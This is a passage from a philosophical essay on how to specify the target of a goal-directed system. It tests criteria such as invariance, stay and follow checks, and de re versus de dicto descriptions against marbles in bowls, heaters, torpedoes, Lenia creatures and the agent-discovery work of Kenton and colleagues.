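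The target is whatever point we choose to measure deflection from. As long as the bowl's lowest point can move, the marble fails one of the two tests under either choice of target. If the target is position 0, the marble's variables are independent, but it fails the invariance test as soon as the bowl moves. If the target is the lowest point, the marble passes the invariance test, but its variables are no longer independent. The heater passes both tests with a single target of 20°C. Disconnecting the wire shows that any deflection is compatible with any heat supply, and once someone reconnects it, the room settles at 20°C in any weather the equipment can handle.

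This suggests a rule that the analyst must be able to specify the target without mentioning the variables that drive the motion. "The lowest point of whatever bowl this is" breaks the rule because it mentions a, which moves the marble. "The temperature outdoors" breaks it for the unheated room. "Wherever it stops" breaks it for every system, because working out where a system stops requires all the variables that drive it.

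The rule goes beyond anything Nagel proposed. His condition concerns whether a system's variables can take any combination of values at one moment. He took the goal state as given and did not restrict how an analyst may word it. A system can satisfy his condition and still have an empty target. Suppose a governor keeps an engine near 100 revolutions per minute by supplying steam in proportion to the shortfall, so that the engine settles at

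100 − L/K,

where L is the load and K the strength of the governor's response. With K = 10, a load of 20 gives 98 and a load of 50 gives 95. An analyst can name the target as "between 94 and 100", which a load of 80 would defeat, or as "100 minus a tenth of the load", which no load can. Nagel's condition treats these two targets alike, while the rule rejects the one that mentions the load.

The rule still admits some pendulums. The rubber pendulum comes to rest directly beneath its pivot whatever the length of the band and the strength of gravity. If the pivot is at position 0, the target "within 0.1 of position 0, measured sideways" is defined without either variable, and the pendulum reaches it whatever their values in that range. It misses only if the analyst moves the pivot or puts the magnet off to one side. If the two pulls are equally strong and the magnet is at position 2, the bob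 in the simple model comes to rest at position 1, outside the target.

The rule, like the penalty for reading the mechanism, depends on the choice of coordinates, so the analyst has to fix the list of variables before applying it.

Applied strictly, the rule rejects some targets that seem legitimate. The target "the temperature on the dial" refers to a variable that drives the heater, and a homing torpedo's target is a ship whose sound steers the torpedo.

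### Obstacles defined by the outcome

Even with a fixed target, an analyst can still choose the range of conditions under which the system has to reach it. Tugby shows how this choice can make the test trivial.

He starts from the fact that systems often fail to reach their goals. When a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears, the cat seems to be aiming to catch a mouse, yet there is no mouse-catching to observe. We could identify the goal by a counterfactual instead, by asking what the cat would have pursued if it had appeared, but this can give the cat too many goals or too few. The cat would have caught a mouse, but it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, so cream would count as a goal too. And if the owner would have offered the cat salmon at the moment the mouse came out, the cat would have ignored the mouse, so catching a mouse would not count as its goal even though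 it had been waiting for one.

Woodfield considered adding a proviso for such cases, that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if there had been no obstacles. Tugby asks what counts as an obstacle. Nobody can list every circumstance that might keep the cat from succeeding. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, the proviso means that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of everything.

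In terms of the invariance test, the analyst is choosing the range Θ to fit the target. For any target T, let

Θ = {θ : E(θ) ∈ T},

and the system passes. Suppose an analyst says that the marble's goal is to be within 0.1 of position 4. Every bowl whose lowest point lies elsewhere is then an obstacle, and in the absence of obstacles the marble always succeeds. This target is small, short to describe, fixed, and independent of a, so it satisfies every limit considered so far.

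The remedy is to specify the range without mentioning the outcome, for example "all bowls whose lowest point lies between −5 and 5". The heater's range is "outdoor temperatures from −10 to 30°C", which anyone can check without knowing whether the room reached 20°C. A range chosen this way may include conditions under which the system fails, and it must include some for the test to be informative.

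Tugby is discouraged about counterfactual analyses, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none can work. Philosophers have had the same trouble with dispositions such as fragility, where each repaired definition has met new counterexamples. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property, a power directed at an end whether or not the end comes about. That would give the cat a definite goal, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether the marble has a power to reach position 0, a power to reach the lowest point, or neither, since the observer can still see only how the marble behaves in various bowls.

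### Value to something

Bedau draws a different lesson from his counterexamples. Adding variables to a pendulum or lengthening its chain of causes changes it only by degree, but he thinks having a goal differs in kind from merely seeming to have one. On his account, the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl need not be of value to anyone or anything, while hunting for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a steady engine benefits the people who use it.

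To test this, Bedau adds value without changing the mechanics. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with the help of a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, and people who set a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He argues that being part of a larger, more complicated system does not explain the difference, because a solar system can also contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

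By value he means a benefit to something with interests of its own, which don't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water sustains the vortex in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. This distinguishes his proposal from the view, which he rejects, that a system has a goal whenever people take an interest in it. He offers value only as a necessary condition. He adds in a note that it can be enough for a suitable person to have believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value.

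The great advantage of describing targets in terms of value is that a system can miss them. If the mammal needs its blood at 90% water, a diseased kidney that holds it at 80% has failed, however persistently it does so. The analyst identifies the target from what the animal needs, regardless of the level the kidney maintains.

The requirement excludes the plain marble under every description, but it doesn't always choose between descriptions. When the balance organ works normally, "the centre of the bowl" and "the lowest point" are the same place and equally good for the creature. They differ only if the organ becomes deformed, and choosing between them then requires knowing which position preserves the creature's balance. The requirement may also exclude too much. A moth gains nothing by circling a lamp, and nobody intended it to do so, yet its flight looks more like the pursuit of a goal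 than the marble's roll does.

Bedau acknowledges that his proposal can be no clearer than the idea of value it relies on. He also considers whether it is circular, since an old tradition in ethics explains a thing's good by its natural end. He replies that one can combine his view with other theories of value, and that concepts which explain each other may still be informative. But circularity would make the proposal fail for the marble in the bowl, because if the marble's good were whatever it naturally tends towards, its target would again be its endpoint.

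### Self-maintenance and distance from equilibrium

Some recent accounts keep the idea of a benefit but tie it to the system's own survival. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to an attractor is too weak a criterion for agency. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all behave in stable or recurrent ways, they write, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. A user or designer assigns the thermostat's function, whereas the parts of a cell help to maintain the organization that keeps them working.

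They distinguish four conditions that other writers often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it what it is. It is goal-directed if it maintains or attains an organization that supports its viability. It is an agent if it can also adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen, and it is open-ended if it can rebuild the space of future possibilities.

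On this view, a goal-directed system's target is roughly the set of states in which the system can go on existing. A marble lasts equally well at the bottom of the bowl or halfway up the side, so the lowest point is not a target in this sense. The jammed heater does nothing to maintain itself, so it isn't goal-directed on this view either, although it met Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium requirement.

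The heater with integral control fails for the same reason, unless its users' purposes count. Excluding it may be acceptable in a theory of organisms, but that puts the working heater and the jammed one back in the same class. Survival is also the wrong target for some organisms, such as Pacific salmon, which swim to the stream where they hatched, spawn and die. A defender can extend the target to the survival of the lineage, but then has to say which larger system counts, and an analyst could choose one to suit the result.

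Heylighen's energy condition may also exclude systems that should count. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* raises this objection with creatures from Lenia, a simulated world in which every cell of a grid holds a value between 0 and 1 and changes according to its neighbours' values. The creatures are patterns that keep their shape as they travel across the grid. The researchers placed four of them in ten environments containing regions that sent them no information, starting each creature in 360 different directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from these regions, though nobody had designed or evolved them to do so. The fourth usually died when it met one.

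The study suggests that a Lenia creature's goal may be to preserve its shape. Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so a rule restricted to systems far from equilibrium would exclude these creatures however rich their behaviour. This objection is sound against a condition that requires energy to flow within the system as described. A defender could count the power the computer draws during the simulation, but the condition would then also admit a simulated marble in a bowl, because simulating the marble draws power too.

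The authors would prefer to place systems on a continuum according to the geometry of their attractors, with the marble at the simple end. Their experiment shows one way to specify a target in such a system. They recorded 5,400 snapshots of each creature moving undisturbed, found a typical profile, and defined the target as every pattern at least as close to that profile as the most unusual snapshot. They kept this set fixed while they blocked the creature's view. Blocking part of the grid changes how cells update, so it is a mechanism change. A creature could miss the target by dying, exploding or turning into something else, and many did.

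The target was therefore derived from an endpoint but isn't guaranteed to contain later ones. It also groups together many different patterns, because the researchers compared only the sorted brightness values of the active cells to make position and heading irrelevant. A creature whose cells were randomly shuffled would count as fully recovered.

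## Requiring the target to be set separately from the rest of the mechanism

A ban on mentioning any variable that drives the motion is too strict if it rules out "the temperature on the dial" as a target. A more permissive rule lets the target depend on the one part of the mechanism that sets it, but on nothing else.

### The stay check and the follow check

Suppose an analyst splits the mechanism θ into a setting s, such as the number on the dial, and the means m, everything else that affects how the system moves. The analyst names a target T(s) for each setting and then intervenes in two ways.

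The stay check changes the means and leaves the setting alone. The endpoint should remain in the same target:

E(m, s) ∈ T(s) for every m in the stated range.

The follow check changes the setting from s to s′ and leaves the means alone. The endpoint should move to the new target:

E(m, s′) ∈ T(s′), where T(s′) does not overlap T(s).

The table shows both checks applied to the three rooms, starting from a 5-degree day and a leak rate k of 0.5. In the last row, the working heater's dial goes from 20 to 22. The jammed heater has no dial, so its stuck rate of supply goes up instead, from 7.5 to 8.5 degrees per hour.

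| Change | Integral control | Jammed heater | Unheated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Outdoor temperature falls to −10 | 20 | 5 | −10 |
| Leak rate rises to 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Someone raises the setting | 22 | 22 | no setting |

Only the heater with integral control passes both checks. The jammed heater passes the follow check, which is easy to pass because changing almost any part of a system moves its endpoint. The stay check is also easy to pass if the target is wide enough. The unheated room, for example, stays "between −12 and 32°C" in all the weather considered so far. The follow check makes such a wide target less useful, because it requires that some setting take the room outside that range.

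The ball in the bowl can't pass both checks, because its one parameter, a, would have to be the means and the setting at once. If a belongs to the means, changing it from 0 to 2 moves the ball away from 0, so the ball fails the stay check. If a is the setting, the ball follows it, but there is nothing left to change in the stay check, so the ball shouldn't count as passing it.

### A robot in the valley

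In *The ground of optimization*, Flint adds a robot to the valley and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball on its own stops against it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. Flint concludes that the robot makes the system more robust, and he places the two systems on a continuous scale, with the ball alone at the weak end.

The robot also adds new ways for the system to fail. Flint distinguishes changes that destroy the robot, such as a cut wire or a scrambled bit in critical code, from changes that give it a new target, such as the flipped sign that sends the ball to the highest point. In the terms used here, the barrier is a stay check and the flipped sign is a follow check.

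Flint's example of retargetability is a robot that moves a vase to a location stored in a few memory registers. A microscopic change to those registers can give the robot a new target location. He thinks this property may point towards the concept of an agent, because anyone who can find such changes can direct the system to targets they choose.

The robot's code can also settle a question that the ball leaves open. Suppose one robot's program refers to height and another's refers to position 0. In a bowl whose lowest point is at 0, they behave alike. If someone moves the lowest point to 2, one robot takes the ball to 2 and the other carries it back up the slope to 0. With the plain ball, nobody can look up which description applies. (Strictly, the robot that seeks low ground fails the stay check, because its target moves with its surroundings, and whether a target may do that is a further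 question.)

The size of the change needed to retarget a system is a poor guide to whether it has a goal. A robot that stores its goal in three places and follows the majority would keep the same goal if a single bit flipped. It is harder to retarget than an ordinary robot, but its goal is just as definite.

### Systems that would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues turned a related idea into an experimental procedure in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They object that Flint's proposal doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and that the ease of redirecting a system doesn't obviously help identify it, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't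 adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their graphs contain two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion, and each has a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on the other object-level variables. An object-level intervention changes a single run after all the mechanisms are set, while a mechanism intervention changes a mechanism in a way the agent can learn about, for example over many trials.

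Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), and this affects its position (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is

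pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that has learned the values of p and q should choose right when both are above a half or both are below, and left when they fall on opposite sides.

| p | q | Best choice | Chance of ending on the right | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left | 0.75 | 0.70 |
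| 0.75 | 0.1 | left | 0.25 | 0.70 |

If the endpoint is the mouse's position, p belongs to the means and q is the setting. When the ice changes, the mouse reverses its choice and is as likely as before to end up on the right. When the cheese moves, the mouse's position changes with it. A clockwork mouse that always chose to go right would find cheese only 30% of the time after either change.

The experimenter first looks for influences between mechanisms by holding every variable fixed except two, varying one of them, and watching whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to p and to q, so the graph gets arrows to that rule from the mechanisms of X and U.

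The experimenter then cuts connections to find out why the rule responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops reacting to changes in the ice, so position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The response to q has to pass two such tests. It must survive when the cheese's downstream effects are cut, and it does because there are none. It must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, and it does, which means that the mouse was reacting because of what its choice could bring about. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake.

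Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, including that agents play optimally under every intervention and that only the mechanisms of decisions respond in the way just described.

The criterion is harder to meet than the two checks with the weather as the means. Suppose someone swaps the heater for a device that cools when the controller calls for heat. In a cold room, the controller then calls for more and more heat and makes the room colder. With k and c both at 0.5, the error soon doubles about every 1.4 hours, until the equipment reaches its limit. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one, since designers who knew about the swap would have built it differently. Similarly, they count the training process of a program that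 learned by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because nothing updates its policy any more.

### Where the mechanism begins

The same procedure can classify the ball as an agent. The two object-level variables are the position where the ball settles and its height there, and the shape of the bowl is the mechanism that assigns a height to each position. Moving the lowest point from 0 to 2 changes where the ball settles, so the ball's rule responds to the mechanism of height. Making the surface flat cuts the connection, because position then has no effect on height. Raising or lowering the flat surface doesn't move the ball, so the response has disappeared. The mouse's choice was labeled a "decision" because it behaved this way, so by the same reasoning the ball's position is a decision and the ball values low ground.

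The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the ball violates the assumption that only decisions respond in this way. But this is a weak defence of the procedure, since an analyst who already knew which variables were decisions would hardly need it.

Now suppose the analyst lists the position of the lowest point as an object-level variable. The ball's rule is then "settle at the lowest point", which stays the same wherever the lowest point is. No mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agent.

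*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with some of the same authors, makes the general objection that the earlier work does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. It presents the mouse example with and without mechanism variables. The two versions are essentially the same causal model, but the procedure finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables. The paper's own measure drops the distinction between mechanism variables and other variables, and scores how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour.

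MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this choice limits their score to describing a system under the conditions in which it normally operates. If the cheese is always on the right, the score can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that runs right, because they behave alike. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious goals that are only correlated with them.

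An appendix to *Discovering Agents* gives a way to justify the division. In its example, a player repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. The player's rule in round two depends on the arm and the reward in round one. Removing those two variables from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the mechanism of the reward to the later rule, and merging the two rounds then gives a graph with two layers. Object-level variables take a new value in each round, while a mechanism persists across rounds and affects the player's rule through experience.

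This division gives a sensible answer for the ball. A ball dropped into a reshaped bowl rolls to the new lowest point the first time, without earlier rounds to learn from, so the shape of the bowl acts within the round and belongs at the object level. The mouse needs earlier trials to find out about the ice. But the finished heater also learns nothing from one day to the next, so the division puts it in the same class as the ball and the unheated room. The division identifies systems that learn, but learning was never the reason for saying the heater has a target.

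In a comment on zac_kenton's (2022) AI Alignment Forum summary, Ryan Carey found that the criterion works well on diagrams whose variables divide neatly into the two kinds. The rounds of a game provide such a division, but the analyst has to supply one for a single room or bowl.

### Which variables the model contains

Even when the division is settled, the verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits the readings, the blueprint is a decision whose utility is the thermometer. They find each answer reasonable for the question its modeller had in mind.

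Abel and colleagues quote the 2023 journal version (p. 2) as stating that the discovery of an agent is relative to a choice of variables, and they take this as support for their view that agency depends on an arbitrary frame. They argue similarly about adaptation. An observer may count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or may say that a system with one fixed rule from inputs to outputs never adapts. The heater adapts to the weather only in the first sense.

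The level of detail in the analyst's model matters too. For example, a common type of learning program has one part that acts and another that estimates how good each action is. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser one contains a single agent. Kenton expects that merging variables wouldn't change whether a model contains any agency, but says he has no results on this. The thermometer example fits his expectation because every version of the model contains a decision. The ball example doesn't, but there the analyst changes how the model treats the bowl's shape, which is more than a change in detail.

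The graphs can still show when a target only appears to be set separately. An earlier proposal for content recommendation would reward a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that the system has no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from data on how past users reacted. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, which would change the target and then the system's policy. The target therefore depends on the people the system is acting on. An ordinary causal diagram leaves out this dependence, but the graph with mechanisms shows it as a path.

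### A dial, a thermometer and a sliding bowl

The two checks require the analyst to separate the setting from the means, but a setting is itself part of the mechanism. The heater's own equation doesn't mark the difference. Suppose the thermometer reads o degrees too high. The controller then follows

du/dt = c(20 − o − T),

and the room settles at 20 − o. With o = 2, it settles at 18°C, exactly as if someone had turned the dial to 18. Only the difference 20 − o appears in the equation, so no record of the room's temperature can show which of the two happened. If thermometer errors belong to the means, the heater fails the stay check. If they count as changes of setting, it passes. Most people would call a wrong reading a fault, but they would be relying on what a thermometer is for.

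An analyst can go further and invent a setting. The jammed heater's room settles at T_out + u/k, and the analyst can call this quantity z and declare it the setting. If the outdoor temperature falls from 5 to −10, the analyst has to raise the supply from 7.5 to 15 degrees per hour to hold z at 20, and the room stays at 20. Raising z to 22 makes the room settle at 22, so the jammed heater passes both checks. The trick works for any mechanism with enough adjustable parts to keep the endpoint in place by changing several at once. This repeats T(θ) = E(θ), with the endpoint renamed as a setting.

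It is reasonable to require that someone be able to change the means and then leave the system alone, and this requirement blocks the redescription. The jammed room fails it because a person has to open the valve whenever the weather turns cold, so that person is keeping the room at 20.

The requirement doesn't block a bowl on a sliding base. Let b be the position of the base and c now the steepness of the bowl, so that the height at x is

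V(x) = c(x − b)²/2.

The ball settles at b. Changing the bowl's steepness or thinning the honey doesn't change the endpoint, but sliding the base from 0 to 2 moves it to 2. The ball passes both checks with a fixed target for each setting, without any compensation. The original bowl would also have passed if its steepness could vary, since b plays the same role here as a did there. The sliding base only gives the analyst an adjustable part to point to.

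One reply is to widen the range of means. Tilting the table adds a steady slope h, so the height becomes c(x − b)²/2 + hx and the ball settles at

b − h/c.

With c = 1 and h = 0.5, it stops half a unit from b and misses a target of "within 0.1 of b". The heater corrects for the matching disturbance. If sunlight adds a constant w degrees per hour, the controller reduces the supply by w and the room returns to 20. This real difference between the two systems is a reason to include steady pushes in any stay check.

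But for many other controllers, the difference is one of degree. The proportional steam governor also settles off target under load, by L/K, which has the same form as h/c. A bowl ten times as steep settles only 0.05 from b under the same tilt, which is close enough to pass. A range of tilts that excludes every bowl will also exclude many governors.

Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic is another possible reply. It excludes a valley, because sliding a whole valley is a large change, but it doesn't exclude a bowl whose base is moved by a motor to a position stored in a memory register. In that case it seems right to say that the motor and its controller aim at the stored position, but the ball still rolls as it did before.

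### A tree with no dial

The constraint has the opposite problem with systems whose settings are hard to isolate. Flint uses "duality" for how far an observer can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and the vase are easy to divide this way, but in his view a tree is not. He rejects the suggestion that the tree's DNA is the optimizing part, because every cell has a copy, so altering the DNA in a few cells is unlikely to change how the tree grows, and because DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree that feeds the cell.

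He nevertheless treats the tree as an intermediate case of retargetability. Changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once. If an experimenter could do that, leaf shape might pass both checks, by keeping its general form when soil and light change and by changing when the genetic code is edited. So the constraint should require only that someone can change the setting without disturbing the means, even if the setting is spread over many places. Even this may be too much for a tree, since one gene can affect both the shape of a leaf and how well it works.

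Flint's target for the tree, however, is maximum size rather than leaf shape. The tree must have grown as many branches and leaves as its soil, air and biology can support. Poorer soil supports a smaller tree, so this target depends on the means and has the same form as "the lowest point of whatever bowl this is". A fixed target height of 30 metres would fail the stay check in a field too dry for the tree to grow that tall.

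It would be a mistake to reject the tree altogether as an optimizing system, because a tree cut down at the base of its trunk can sprout a new one and grow again, and few artefacts recover so well. But this recovery from damage to the tree's state is no evidence that its target is "maximum size" in particular, just as the ball's return after a push is no evidence that its target is "the lowest point".

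### Fixing the description in advance

Most of the manoeuvres in these examples depend on redescribing the target after seeing the result. One analyst watches the room settle at 18 and then decides that the thermometer error was a change of setting. Another sees the ball stop at 2 and then says that a was the setting all along. To prevent both, the analyst must write down, before intervening, the target for each setting, which parts of the system count as the setting, and the range of changes to the means. The study of Lenia creatures partly met this requirement by keeping each creature's target fixed while blocking its view.

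The rule does most against targets copied from results. Suppose a target may consist of up to three intervals, each 0.2 wide, in the ball's range of 10. After watching the ball settle in three bowls, an analyst can always find such a target that fits. Three separate intervals chosen beforehand cover 6% of the range, so if the lowest points fall at random, the chance that all three endpoints land in the target is

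0.06³ ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 4,600. The two analysts may name the same target, but only the second has learned anything from the pass. The rule also stops an analyst from dismissing every failure as an obstacle, because the range of conditions is already on paper.

Advance notice does not exclude rules that anyone could write down without knowing the results, such as "the lowest point", "wherever it stops" or the formula T_out + u/k. It therefore has to be combined with the stay check, which forbids the target to depend on the means. An analyst who lists *a* among the means can no longer use "the lowest point". One who lists *a* as the setting has to name other means, such as steepness and tilt, and risk failing the check on those.

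This requirement is often hard to meet because the observer doesn't yet know how to describe the target. A biologist watching an unfamiliar animal may not know what it is seeking until it has reacted to several changes. The biologist can use the early trials to form a guess, then fix that description and test it with new changes. If the animal has gone to the food in three different places, the guess might be "food" or "the warmest spot", and the next trial should put the food somewhere cold to tell the two apart.

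## Targets that properly depend on circumstances

An animal that goes to food wherever someone puts it has no fixed target. It fails the invariance test if the target is any one small patch of ground, but passes if the target is "the nearest food". Similarly, a homing torpedo passes only if the target is "wherever the ship is", and a gradient-descent program only if the target is "the minimum of the objective it was given". A ban on all targets that depend on circumstances would exclude all three.

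Early accounts of purpose allowed targets that depend on circumstances. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) describe a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. They say a clock is not purposeful in this sense, because it does not move towards a final condition.

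A simple equation shows why these targets cause trouble. Put the ship at position s on a line and the torpedo at x, and let the torpedo's speed be proportional to the distance left to cover. (This would make a poor weapon, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) Then

dx/dt = −(x − s),

which is the equation for the ball in honey with s in place of a. The torpedo ends at s and the ball ends at a. A test that looks only at endpoints can't accept "wherever the ship is" and reject "the lowest point".

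### A program with a new objective

Flint's square-root program raises the same problem. It minimizes (x² − 2)², and someone can give it (x² − 3)² instead.

| Objective | Output | "The square root of two" | "The minimum of the supplied objective" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x² − 2)² | 1.414 | passes | passes |
| (x² − 3)² | 1.732 | fails | passes |

The ball produces the same pattern when the bowl moves, with "position 0" in the third column and "the lowest point" in the fourth. Yet the relative description seems right for the program, since a minimizer that returned 1.414 for every objective would be broken. Flint also uses a relative description when he discusses gradient descent in general in *The ground of optimization*, where the target is every configuration of the computer whose memory holds the true location of the optimum.

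The code does differ from the ball in one way. It calculates the objective and its slope on separate lines, from separate formulas, and only the slope affects the estimate. If someone changes the 2 to a 3 in the objective line alone, the program still settles at 1.414, although the objective's minimum is now at 1.732. In a bowl, nobody can move the lowest point without changing some of the slopes.

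### One particular lion, or any lion

Philosophers have a standard distinction for goals like these. "Ernest is hunting a lion" has two readings, which Cohen (2008) sets out in logical notation while discussing the philosopher W. V. Quine. In words, they are:

- There is a lion that Ernest is striving to find.
- Ernest is striving for there to be a lion that he finds.

The *de re* reading is about a particular thing, such as a lion that has escaped from a circus. The *de dicto* reading is about whatever fits a description, so any lion will do. In Quine's other example, someone who wants a sloop may want a particular boat or may only want "relief from slooplessness".

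For endpoints, the two readings become:

- *De re*: there is a place p such that E(θ) = p for every θ.
- *De dicto*: for every θ, E(θ) = D(θ), where D is a description such as "the lowest point".

The heater with integral control satisfies the first condition, with p = 20°C. The torpedo, the program and the ball satisfy only the second. If D can be any rule, the second condition is as trivial as T(θ) = E(θ), so it needs a limit on which descriptions can serve as D. When a person wants a sloop but no particular one, the description is part of what the person wants, whereas the analyst supplied the ball's description.

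The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* traces the distinction to verbs that don't allow one name for a thing to replace another. Someone can want the nearest boat without wanting the leakiest boat in the harbour, even if they are the same boat. With a system that can't talk, an experimenter has to separate the descriptions physically. Flint mentions that if he moves his sleeping dog a few inches, the dog still finds its water bowl when it wakes. Its target could be that spot on the floor, that bowl, or the nearest water. Moving the bowl separates the spot from the other two, and putting a second bowl closer to the dog separates the original bowl from the nearest water.

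Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the day. Wright thought this kept both the light around them and their oxygen supply roughly constant. Artificial lights can separate the two, and Wright concluded that the goal is constant light, while the function of the behaviour is a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. The experiment can still distinguish two descriptions that fit the plankton's natural behaviour equally well. However, testing the ball on a surface with two dips also distinguishes "the lowest point" from "a local minimum", so fitting the result of such an experiment doesn't make a description a proper target.

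### Three rules for proper dependence

A rule for D should accept the torpedo, the animal and the program, and reject the ball. James's iron filings press against a card that covers the magnet, and the rule should also reject them when an analyst describes them as seeking the least energy the card allows. The table gives the results for three candidate rules and a stricter version of the second.

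| Rule | Torpedo | Animal | Program | Ball | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target may refer to the environment but not to the mechanism | passes | passes | depends on where the objective is | depends on whether the bowl is environment | passes |
| The system must carry information about what the target refers to | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| The same, and what steers the system must differ from what moves it | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
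| The system must be able to miss | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

### Where the environment begins

The first rule excludes the ball only if the analyst counts the bowl as part of the system, as Flint does. The rule sounds natural because a ship isn't part of a torpedo, but a bowl isn't part of a ball either, and the card and magnet aren't part of the filings. Flint also counts the whole computer as part of the system, so the rule excludes a program whose objective is in its own memory. The same program would qualify if the objective arrived by cable from another machine.

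What counts as "the nearest food" depends on what the animal can digest as well as on its environment. Koalas, for example, eat eucalyptus leaves that would poison most other mammals. A strict version of the rule would therefore exclude the animal's target too.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what the observer defines as the agent. It compares the observer to a tailor who designs the agent by choosing where to cut. When many starting states lead to one outcome, information about the starting state has to pass to something outside the agent. In a football match, for example, the ball can end up in the goal from anywhere on the pitch, but the players' movements differ according to where it started.

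This argument does require the boundary to leave out whatever absorbs the information. But this requirement doesn't rule out the ball, because the honey and the bowl absorb its heat and so belong outside the boundary. "The lowest point of the bowl" then refers to the environment, and the rule allows it.

### Signals from the target

The second rule draws on Rosenblueth and colleagues, who hold that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time. They contrast this with a machine that is set to hit a lamp but can't detect light. If the lamp is moved, the machine still goes to the old place, so the rule correctly excludes "wherever the lamp is" as its target. Once a snake begins to strike at a frog, it gets no further signals from the frog, but it still satisfies the rule because one earlier signal is enough.

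If carrying information only means that one thing varies with another, the ball passes too, because its resting place reveals where the lowest point is. Any system's endpoint carries information in this sense about whatever determined it. The rule could require the information to be present before the system arrives, but in a simple bowl the slope beneath a moving ball already shows which way the lowest point lies. Flint's program uses only that kind of information, since each step depends on the slope at the current estimate.

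Requiring a full inner representation of the goal would be too strict. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that a mouse can be directed towards cheese without being aware of the whole goal, because the environment partly defines it. Requiring a signal from the goal itself is also too strict for people. Lee and McShea recount Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which can't send signals if they don't exist. Such a search has a *de dicto* target, meaning that the searcher is guided only by a description, which nothing fits.

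It is more useful to ask how the information acts on the system. Sound from the ship only changes the angle of the torpedo's rudder, while the torpedo's own engine moves it forward. Gravity and the slope determine the ball's direction and also move it, and the magnet's pull does both for the filings.

Rosenblueth and colleagues make almost this distinction. They look for purpose only in active behaviour, in which the input doesn't directly power the output, and set aside passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object. But their passive class is too broad, because it also includes the soaring flight of a bird. Under their definition, a vulture gliding towards a carcass would have no purpose unless it flapped its wings. The stricter rule in the table requires only that what steers the system differ from what moves it. The vulture meets this rule because air currents carry it while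 the sight or smell of the carcass steers it.

The stricter rule gives the right answer for all five examples, but applying it requires looking inside the system. Like the demand for an indirect causal link, it can treat systems that behave alike differently. Under this rule, "the lowest point" counts as the target of a motorized ball that senses the slope and drives itself downhill, but not as the target of an ordinary ball. Someone who wants a purely behavioural definition can't use this rule.

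The rule also leaves the choice of description open. If a buoy plays a recording of the ship's engine, the torpedo heads for the buoy. It has missed if its target was "the ship" and succeeded if its target was "the loudest engine noise". In Lee and McShea's example, passing whales draw a torpedo off course, and it turns back towards the ship when the distraction disappears. The whales count as a distraction only because the ship is the target. An analyst who always named the target as "wherever the signal leads" could never report that a decoy had diverted the torpedo, and this target would be as empty as "wherever it stops".

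### The chance of missing

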